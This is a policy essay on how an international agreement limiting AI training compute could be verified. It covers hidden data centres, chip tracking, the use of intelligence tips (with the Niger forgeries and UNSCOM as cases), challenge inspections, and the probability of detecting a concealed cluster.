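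A verifier can at best interview people around the secret project. It has to wait for someone inside to volunteer information, whereas an intelligence agency can recruit an insider. The IAEA has depended on tips for much the same reason.

### What outsiders can now map

During the Cold War, only a few governments could have mapped a rival's largest industrial sites from orbit, but private researchers now map data centres this way. Epoch AI's map initially covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of all those delivered, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

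The researchers combine commercial satellite images with permits and company statements. They estimate a site's computing capacity partly from the cooling equipment on and around it, and TechSpot mentions gas turbine permits as another source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, and that images provide an independent check that could also be used in a future AI agreement.

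Outsiders have studied China in a similar way. In their *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American think tank, counted more than 750 exaFLOP/s of projected capacity, well above the official targets. That would be 750,000 H100-equivalents if the projects' capacity figures are in the same number format as the H100 figure used here, which is far from certain. Strider and SCSP found 856 organisations taking part, at least 88 of which had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Strider sells intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in striking findings, but the report shows that a private firm can identify hundreds of participants in a rival state's programme.

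All of this is easier than finding B's building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the search for sites begins with company announcements, news, other databases, social media and satellite images. Most of these sources lead to sites that somebody has talked about. A secret site's chance of appearing on the map is therefore probably much lower than the 44% coverage figure, though no one has measured it.

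The other 56% is not being deliberately concealed either. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's caveat that sites under 100 megawatts attract fewer reports but could add up to a lot of computing power. With newer chips, B's site would fall below that threshold. Epoch AI also points out that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret. B could exploit this by renting space for its training run in an ordinary commercial data centre, which the map would show with no sign of anything wrong.

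An open country is also easier to map than a closed one. The first 13 sites were all in the United States, where researchers can read permits and local papers report on new substations. In an agreement between the United States and China, China would probably learn more from open sources about American data centres than the United States would about Chinese ones. The United States would then have to rely more heavily than China on its intelligence agencies, because China could get much of the same kind of information from a website.

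Open sources are most useful for ruling sites out. If electricity records and satellite images leave 60 unexplained buildings in B, a few analysts could probably account for most of them using permits, job advertisements and old photographs, which would give the agencies and inspectors a much shorter list.

### Buried, sunken and scattered sites

The seabed is the one unusual hiding place that researchers have examined closely. Teague and colleagues conclude that B could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents there, in perhaps 75 to 100 steel pods. In open coastal water, the heat would disperse before a satellite could detect it. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, usually inside B's territorial waters, and a transformer's hum sounds like that of any other electrical equipment offshore.

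But B would have to lay the power cables first. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can handle cables that large, and most commercial ships broadcast their position. Pods also can't be opened for the daily repairs that a large training run needs. Teague and colleagues therefore think B would do better underground, or best of all in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. An underground site still needs power, ventilation and somewhere to put the excavated rock, so the digging is probably easier to detect than the computing.

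Splitting the cluster across several sites is a more serious problem for the verifier. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps before combining its results with the others, so slower connections between distant buildings are enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Seven such sites would hold 35,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the three-month run at the ceiling. Each would draw about 5 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's classifier stopped working.

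In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect gave an early public demonstration of training across distant sites. It used chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per fragment, this took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. The run is two years old and used the public internet, so it sets a minimum for what is possible but is weak evidence of what a state could do with its own fibre between sites.

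Companies have lawful reasons to improve these methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. It says companies may respond by spreading a training run over several locations. B could then use techniques that others had developed openly.

Scattering also has disadvantages for B. Every extra site needs its own staff, power supply and cover story, and anyone who finds one site can follow its link to another. If each of the seven sites had a 20% chance of discovery, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one being found would be 79%.

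Scher and Thiergart therefore conclude that a verifier should concentrate on tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Chips are closer to what the agreement limits, and a chip count doesn't depend on how B distributes them. They would still monitor data centres. Chips that disappeared from the records before tracking began can only be found by searching.

### How likely is detection?

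Few estimates have been published, and none is based on a test against a state that was actually hiding something. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site could be detected, rather than the probability of detecting one. They consider unconcealed sites mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also use ownership records to derive a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest, which leaves something like a million with no known owner. This bound is ten times the size of B's cluster, so it does little to rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

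*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a supplement to it gives the most specific forecast of how much computing power China could divert before the deal. According to a reader who quotes the forecast in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that both sides are competent, that the United States follows the scenario's policies, and that China begins a year before the deal.

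The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. If that is at most 1.4% of the world's total, the total must be over 100 million, so the scenario assumes several times today's stock. The same percentages of the 31 million estimated for mid-2026 would be between 31,000 and 430,000, though they may not hold for a smaller stock. If they do, even the low end is about enough for a three-month run at the ceiling. The group says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their forecast also deserves some caution because they favour such a deal, and it could be wrong in either direction.

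The forecast stops on the day the deal begins, so it doesn't cover how long a secret project would stay hidden afterwards. That depends largely on whether B still has to build the data centre. Suppose, for illustration, that agencies and inspectors together have a 50% chance of finding the site in any year of activity. If construction takes 18 months and training takes one, they have a 67% chance of finding it before the run ends. If the building and chips were already in place, they have only the month of training to find it, and the chance falls to about 5%.

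A verifier should therefore want to know what B built in the years before it signed. Commercial satellite archives can partly show this. The time-lapse images on Epoch AI's map already let anyone follow a site's construction year by year, and an analyst who has reason to suspect a particular warehouse could look up when its cooling plant appeared.

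## How should a tip from an intelligence agency be used?

Suppose one of state A's agencies tells the verifier that a warehouse in state B holds 32,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, enough to reach the ceiling in three months. The tip may well be right, and inspectors have found secret nuclear plants after similar tips. But the verifier can't announce a violation based on the tip alone. It probably doesn't know who the informant is or how many people the story passed through. A also has a stake in the finding, since a violation by B could justify sanctions or A's own departure from the agreement. B will say that A invented the tip, and outsiders can't rule that out unless the verifier has other evidence to show them.

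Agencies also tend to share intelligence late and only in part. If A quotes an intercepted message, B learns which channel to stop using, and revealing a detail that only four people knew could expose the source and get them killed. Agencies that exchange material usually forbid the recipient to pass it on without the originator's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier might copy this practice. A government may also withhold intelligence to keep its advantage. As long as B doesn't know that A has found the warehouse, A can keep watching it, sabotage it, or reveal it when that suits A best.

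### The Niger documents

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments argued that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear weapons programme. Their evidence included documents about an agreement to buy uranium from Niger. According to *Iraq* (2003), an internal CIA note from March of that year, Britain had made Iraq's interest in foreign uranium a centrepiece of a white paper in autumn 2002. Yet the United States gave the IAEA the documents only in February 2003, after the IAEA asked for information. According to the note, the documents came from a foreign government, and American officials had warned the inspectors that the United States could not confirm the reports.

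The IAEA then needed about a month to check the documents. It asked both governments, which denied any sale, but they would presumably have denied a real one too. Iraq added that one of its officials had toured several African countries in February 1999, which might have started the story. The IAEA learned more by obtaining genuine letters from Niger's government and comparing their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed. In his statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he called these specific allegations unfounded but promised that the IAEA would follow up any further evidence. The CIA did not dispute the conclusion.

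Some signs of forgery were obvious. CNN (2003) cited sources who called the president's signature on one letter "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister 14 years earlier. Agencies often prefer to share only a summary, and an inspector who received only a summary of these letters could not have noticed either problem. The IAEA also says that "a number of States" provided the documents. This could easily be mistaken for corroboration, but several governments can hand over copies of the same forgery.

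A tip can also be accurate and still mislead. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, but it was disputed whether they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The IAEA examined design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, interviewed Iraqi staff, and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but 81-millimetre rockets. Similarly, an agency might correctly report that B had bought a hundred large cooling units but be wrong about what B was using them to cool.

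A week before the invasion of Iraq, the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the threat of war could politicise inspectors' work and push them to produce definite answers. The IAEA had already exposed the forgery, but the war began less than two weeks after ElBaradei announced this.

### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

In the other failure, governments took information from an inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence, equipment and many of its staff, and Iraq accused it of spying for the United States.

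In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had learned a good deal through UNSCOM. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of the security services that were hiding the weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The security services also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the information reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Butler denied that his inspectors had helped American intelligence. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), the Secretary-General's spokesman said there were "only rumours", but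 that the charges, if true, would damage UN disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere.

In March, Gellman (1999), citing documents and anonymous American officials, reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not requested and from which it never received any intelligence. UNSCOM's cameras covered more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications. Officials in Washington wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. They had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections but thought discovery unlikely.

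Butler reportedly told associates that, if this was true, the Americans had played him and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, "for suckers". Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything that did not belong. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it.

Iraq had already barred inspectors in August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring that October, but the reports made it harder to restart inspections. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) found that officials and diplomats doubted the inspection system would survive. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and that December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until late 2002.

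Meanwhile, a UN panel had recommended that the inspectorate's relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only" (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Governments could give inspectors information and discuss it with them to clarify it, but the inspectorate should serve no purpose except its mandate. It should also employ its own staff wherever possible instead of borrowing them. The panel expected governments to share more if they trusted the inspectorate to keep secrets. The new inspectorate adopted the one-way rule and recruited its inspectors directly.

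Under the one-way rule, an agency never hears what inspectors found, so it can't easily tell whether its informant is reliable. A compute agreement should probably adopt the rule anyway, because the foreign power meters and network taps that B would let into its data centres are uncomfortably similar to UNSCOM's camera relays. If A's agencies supplied the devices or the technicians, B could cite UNSCOM as a reason to refuse them.

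### How many alarms would be false?

Honest suspicions will also mostly be wrong if suspicious buildings are common and hidden clusters are rare. Suppose B has 1,000 buildings that look as if they might contain undeclared chips, and one of them does. Analysts have a test, perhaps based on satellite images of cooling equipment, that catches a hidden cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings. It will flag about 50 innocent buildings (5% of 999) and probably the cluster, so each flagged building has less than a 2% chance of being the cluster.

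Now suppose the analysts apply a second check, with the same error rates but independent of the first, to the buildings already flagged.

| Checks passed | Innocent buildings still flagged | Chance that the cluster is still flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 100% | 0.1% |
| One | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| Two | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| Three | 0.12 | 73% | 85% |

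The second check reduces the false alarms from about 50 to two or three. It also gives the analysts another chance to dismiss the real cluster, but that risk is usually worth taking because inspections are scarce. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. After one check, inspectors could visit 20 of about 51 flagged buildings in the first year and would have roughly a 35% chance of reaching the cluster. After two checks, they could visit every building still flagged and would have an 81% chance.

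These figures hold only if the two checks make different mistakes. Electricity records are a poor second check on images of cooling equipment, because both would flag a cryptocurrency mine. If half of the 50 innocent buildings also failed the second check, 25 would remain under suspicion. Purchase records would be a better second check, since most large mines use a different kind of chip. Reports from two agencies count as a single check if both rely on the same informant.

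Inspectors in Iraq dealt with many such leads. Satellite images showed buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt after inspectors left in 1998, and by March 2003 the IAEA had found no sign of renewed nuclear work in them. The IAEA (2003) carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations, 27 of them new. The leads for the new locations came from remote monitoring, analysis or other states. The American-led search after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme either.

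### An inspection that nobody has requested

A visit would settle most cases if the verifier can get in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has unusually strong rules on access for inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to resolve doubts among themselves, and a member asked for clarification has ten days to answer. But any member can skip this stage and request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-state council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

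The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border and has no right to refuse them. It can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive before letting them into the site, and in the meantime they can monitor the exits. The inspection can last 84 hours. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, logging off computers or limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms that they pick. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. Afterwards the council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

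As far as the public record shows, no state has made such a request. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to "establish a precedent". The OPCW has to stay prepared regardless, and its members asked it in 2013 to keep improving its readiness (OPCW, 2022).

In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker, an arms control specialist at Green Cross International, about why the United States did not send inspectors to those sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them.

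Governments have not fully explained their reluctance to request inspections, but there are several likely reasons. The accuser must give grounds for its request, which may expose a source. The evidence may be gone when inspectors arrive, making the accused look innocent and embarrassing the accuser. The accused may retaliate by requesting inspections of the accuser's military sites. And because nobody has used the procedure, the first request would be a very serious accusation. A compute agreement could avoid this last problem by requiring each side to make several such visits a year, some to buildings chosen at random, so that a visit would not by itself imply an accusation.

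### From tip to finding

The tip about B's warehouse would have to go through several stages before it could support a judgement, and the agreement needs rules for each stage.

Any member state should be able to submit a tip to the verifier, and so should individuals, anonymously if they wish, as Scher and colleagues propose. A small office would record who sent the tip and how the sender claims to know. Given the Niger affair, the office should ask for original documents when the sender can supply them. Few people outside the office need to know the sender's name.

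Analysts then check the tip against B's declaration and at least one source that does not come from A. For example, 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, including servers and cooling, or perhaps half that if B has newer chips with the same total computing power. If the warehouse has a 5-megawatt grid connection and no generators, the tip is wrong or refers to another building. This stage should take days, because the training run could finish within 90 days. If training has reportedly already begun, the verifier may have to act on weaker corroboration than it would like.

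If the suspicion remains, the verifier asks B what the building is for. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, B must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. To answer, B needs to know what it is accused of, but not who told the verifier. Often the verifier can base the question on something it is free to show, such as a commercial photograph of the cooling plant. If it can't, the question may reveal the informant, so A should be able to withdraw the tip before the verifier asks.

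An unsatisfactory answer leads to a challenge inspection. The draft gives B 24 hours to open the building, and officials may search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both B and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. B could erase its disks within the 24 hours, but it would struggle to remove 4,000 eight-chip servers, most of which weigh over 100 kilograms. Erasing the data would not hide the violation, because undeclared chips are a violation in themselves. B could also log off its computers, as the chemical treaty allows, without hiding the chips. At a declared site, inspectors need to learn how the chips have been used, so letting the state log off its computers could make the visit useless.

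The draft's worst weakness is its rule for approving challenge inspections. Its council starts with only the United States and China, and both must consent to an inspection, so either could veto one at its own warehouse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. That rule is much better, but it can't work with two members. Each country could instead have a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot veto, much as the missile treaties gave each side a quota of inspections at declared bases.

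The draft is also inconsistent about secrecy. It requires confidential information to be protected and allows inspectors to give the council only what bears on the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Taken literally, this last requirement would send an American tip about a Chinese site to the Chinese government. No agency would submit a tip on those terms, so the drafters should exempt tips and let the sender decide who sees them. Information from the visit needs similar limits. The country that sent the tip should learn whether the warehouse contained chips, but it doesn't need the floor plan. The agreement should also penalize staff who leak information from the visit.

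The verifier should then publish a finding based only on evidence B has had a chance to examine and dispute, such as serial numbers, photographs and B's own records. The finding can leave out the tip. If the verifier finds no violation at the warehouse, it should publish that too, and note privately that this sender was wrong.

B may refuse the visit whatever the treaty says, so the agreement should set the consequences in advance. The verifier could report the refusal and, until B lets inspectors in, record the warehouse in B's accounts as holding as many chips as its power supply could run. If the draft's council finds a violation, it can also demand extra monitoring, require B to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But it makes these decisions by consensus too, so B could block all of them if it sat on the council.

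## Could a verifier do without intelligence agencies?

Tips can be forged, governments can withhold them, and UNSCOM's dealings with American intelligence damaged its standing with countries whose cooperation it needed. A verifier might reasonably prefer to refuse tips and gather its own evidence.

### The case for self-sufficiency

Most states could not supply useful intelligence. Only a few have the satellites and informants to look for a hidden data centre in the United States or China, and those few include the two states the agreement would mainly restrain. If the verifier depended on them, two or three governments would in effect choose which suspicions it investigated.

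A finding also has to convince states that trust neither side. When the IAEA called the Niger documents forgeries, it could point to genuine letters it had obtained itself. Inspectors who have read the serial numbers on undeclared chips also have their own evidence, so nobody has to trust state A's spies.

Chips may also be easier to account for than uranium. A state can mine uranium at home and enrich it with machines from its own workshops, but it can't make an H100 that way. A verifier that tracked every chip from the few factories that make them could discover that 32,000 were missing without finding the building that held them.

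This argument is sound for chips made under supervision. But somebody still has to search for the about 31 million H100-equivalents that predate any tracking, and for any chips state B makes in factories that it closes to foreigners.

### Inspectors everywhere

Suppose the inspectors do the searching. B has 1,000 buildings that could hold an undeclared cluster, and inspectors visit each one every three months. If each visit takes four people two days, the visits take 32,000 working days a year, which requires about 160 inspectors. The IAEA has more inspectors than that, so the cost is manageable.

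In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly argue that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible weapons site in Iraq continuously, for far less than the 2003 war cost. They also cite Germany after the First World War, where Allied supervisors checked the army and tried to keep civil aviation separate from military aviation. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had worked.

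But Germany had just lost a war, and in Iraq nobody had such complete access until after the invasion. When the great powers discussed similar inspections for themselves between the wars, Britain refused.

Inspectors with less access have struggled to show that declarations were complete. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme for years after the Gulf War, despite UNSCOM's unusual powers. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered this hidden work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The case shows how much can depend on one insider, and only agencies can recruit insiders. But American intelligence had missed the hidden work too, so the case is weak evidence that agencies are reliable.

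### Why a rival refuses access

Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, ask why states so rarely limit their weapons when both sides would save money by doing so. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

In their model, A monitors and B may arm in secret. B keeps its promise only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. If we ignore a factor that makes later gains worth slightly less, the condition is:

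*(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

- *λ* is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds within one period.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects the effort in that period.
- *S* is what the two sides save by having an agreement, and so the most that A can offer B for complying.
- *G* is how much better off B would be if it succeeded than if A caught and punished it.
- *k* is what the effort costs B.

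The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, since A withdraws the reward if it detects B's effort or the effort succeeds. For illustration, let *S* be 10, *G* 60 and *k* 1. If B's effort has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, A needs at least a 16% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10%, A needs at least a 44% chance. Doubling B's speed almost triples the detection rate A needs, which is a problem for a compute agreement because training runs are quick.

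Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes A can meet it through intelligence alone. The Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. If intelligence is not enough, B has to admit inspectors or report more about itself. But the inspectors may also learn where B is weak. Beyond a certain level of access, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement, so B won't allow more than that level, a limit called the security requirement. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

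Intelligence can therefore partly replace access. Suppose A needs a 44% chance of detection and its agencies would achieve 25% on their own. If inspectors and agencies miss different things, the inspectors need only about 26%. Without the agencies, they need the full 44%, and B has to give them more access. Even with a bigger budget, a verifier that gives up intelligence to look neutral must ask for more intrusive inspections, which B is more likely to refuse.

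Iraq fits the model well. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and Special Security Office sites. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him, at a time when the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Treating refused access as a violation of a compute agreement could repeat that mistake, so the agreement should at least let B offer another way to settle the question.

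Governments can also exaggerate the danger. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants either. A few years later the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

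Coe and Vaynman's explanation is probably incomplete. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### Data centres with secrets inside

Coe and Vaynman argue that the two requirements conflict most when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets are "colocated" with what they are checking. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press should be fairly easy to open to inspectors, while a military one in a secretive country should be very hard.

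Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control agreements. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks borrows their contrast between a missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It places AI clusters between the two. They are big industrial installations, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor checking only whether a training run stayed under the limit might also learn which sites do national-security work, where the bottlenecks are and how fast the state could mobilise its computing power.

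Suppose B's intelligence service uses 2,000 of the 20,000 H100s at B's declared site. If inspectors examine all the chips equally, they may learn how much computing the service uses and when it is busy. If B may exempt the 2,000 chips, it could use them to complete about a quarter of a forbidden training run in a year. Ten sites with the same exemption would have 20,000 unmonitored chips, which could complete a forbidden run in about five months.

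B could move the secret work into separate buildings and accept a strict cap on the number of chips there. Inspectors could then examine the commercial site freely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices. But the separate buildings would be obvious targets in a war. B would also have to show that it had not exceeded the cap, so inspectors would still need to count chips at the most sensitive sites, though counting would reveal much less than examining what the chips compute.

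### Releasing only the answer

The War on the Rocks article proposes that monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that B should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. The missile sensor is an encouraging precedent because it was also used to answer a narrow question.

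The article says that nobody knows whether this can be done for AI clusters against a state. There is good reason for doubt, because repeated answers can reveal more than any single one. Aggregate reports from B's data centres might show how often a laboratory starts an experiment, and records of chip failures might show how reliable B's computing is. A could combine these answers with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. A could also store the answers and have a better AI system analyse them five years later, so B would have to consider what A might infer in future as well as now.

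If B's monitoring system released only one answer a month, A would learn little about B's daily work, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run between two answers. The article argues more generally that each improvement in AI verification can make another problem worse. For example, better analysis of the same data reveals more violations but also more secrets.

Engineers could partly test this before anyone signs an agreement. They could build a filter, give its output to a team with good outside data, and see what the team can work out about the data centre. A successful attempt would show the designers what to fix, but a failed one would not prove much, because a state would have more data and time.

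### Two proposals for dividing the work

Harack and colleagues assume fairly difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and intelligence agencies and armies use AI for secret work that the agreement may still have to cover. They conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for verifying rules about computation, because one state cannot reliably know in detail what another is computing. These methods can show the broad outline of a state's activity, such as how much it is investing in chips and power.

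For the details, they propose installing hardware built only for verification in data centres, and setting up a jointly verified data centre. Both sides would confirm that its machines and software do only what they should, so that it could check confidential records without revealing them. They judge that rules on computation in data centres are not verifiable now but would be after five years of serious work.

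David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that China's promises on AI could not be checked as Soviet ones had been. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues' assessment implies that he is right about today, but not necessarily about the early 2030s.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives intelligence agencies a much bigger role. They help to find existing chips. The United States and China also verify independently of the shared technical body that informs them both, because the draft assumes so little trust that each country must be able to check compliance for itself.

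| | Harack and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Checking known chips | Special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre | Inspectors with continuing physical access at first, and tamper-resistant features in the chips later |
| Use of national intelligence | A broad picture of chips and power | Finding chips, and independent checks by the United States and China |
| Protection of secrets | Central to the design | Weaker; the authors accept some risk of leaks |
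| Readiness | Needs a few years of serious work | Technically sufficient now, in the authors' view |

The two proposals partly complement each other, because special-purpose hardware monitors known chips and intelligence helps to find unknown ones. Verifiers would also have more to find under Scher and colleagues' proposal, which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling in the A and B example, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. At the rate assumed earlier, about 320 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months. They would draw about a third of a megawatt, less than many supermarkets, so satellites would be almost no help. Finding a cluster that small would require good chip tracking and informants.

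American and Chinese experts have also published joint work, but less of it concerns verification than the headlines suggest. In September 2026, Reuters reported on a proposal for "nuclear-style safeguards", set out in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to decide on AI-enabled cyberattacks against the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines around the same systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. These measures cover military uses of AI and do not limit training compute.

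*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), also by Chinese and Western researchers, comes closer. It discusses how to turn AI commitments into checkable claims, and groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It does not claim that these methods are ready to use. They differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

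### What intelligence adds to the odds

Harack and colleagues note that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several. A small calculation shows how much combining tools can achieve and when it fails.

Suppose B has a hidden cluster. The chip accounts have a 50% chance of revealing it within a year, electricity records 40%, and A's intelligence agencies 30%. (All three figures are invented.) If the methods are independent, B escapes only when all of them miss:

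*1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.21 = 79%*

Without the agencies the figure is 70%, so giving them up seems to lower it by only nine percentage points. A verifier might consider neutrality worth that reduction.

Suppose that B owns both its main chipmaker and its electricity grid. A single order to falsify the records defeats the first two methods if people obey it and the false figures match. Only the agencies are left, so the chance of detection falls from 79% to 30%, and it would be zero without them.

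| Methods that B's deception defeats | Detection with agencies | Detection without agencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 70% |
| Chip accounts and electricity records | 30% | 0% |
| Chip accounts and agencies | 40% | 40% |
| Electricity records and agencies | 50% | 50% |

The agencies are therefore more valuable as insurance than they appear from the first row. If the order to falsify the records has a one-in-four chance of working, the average chance of detection is about 67% with the agencies and 53% without them. The agencies can also fail at the same time as another method. B might hide the cluster in a mine with its own generators and staff who never leave. That would defeat the electricity records and most of the spying, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on the chip accounts.

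Repeating the checks for a second year would raise the chance of detection from 79% to 96%, but only if the second year's results were independent of the first's. They probably wouldn't be, since a deception that worked once is likely to work again.

Arithmetic can't determine how high the figure has to be. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

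### States with neither agencies nor factories

Most members of a wide agreement would resemble state C, which has no chip factory or spy satellites, and whose only large data centre is rented to a company from B. If the verifier reports that B has broken the agreement and A asks C to join sanctions, C needs a way to judge whether the finding is true.

One model is the network that detects nuclear tests, which sends its raw data to every member. C could check chip accounts in a similar way, since adding up chips made, shipped and received takes no special skill. But the records behind the totals contain commercial and military secrets, and sending them to 150 governments would be nearly the same as publishing them. C would probably have to settle for the totals and the right to have an expert it trusts examine the records in a secure room.

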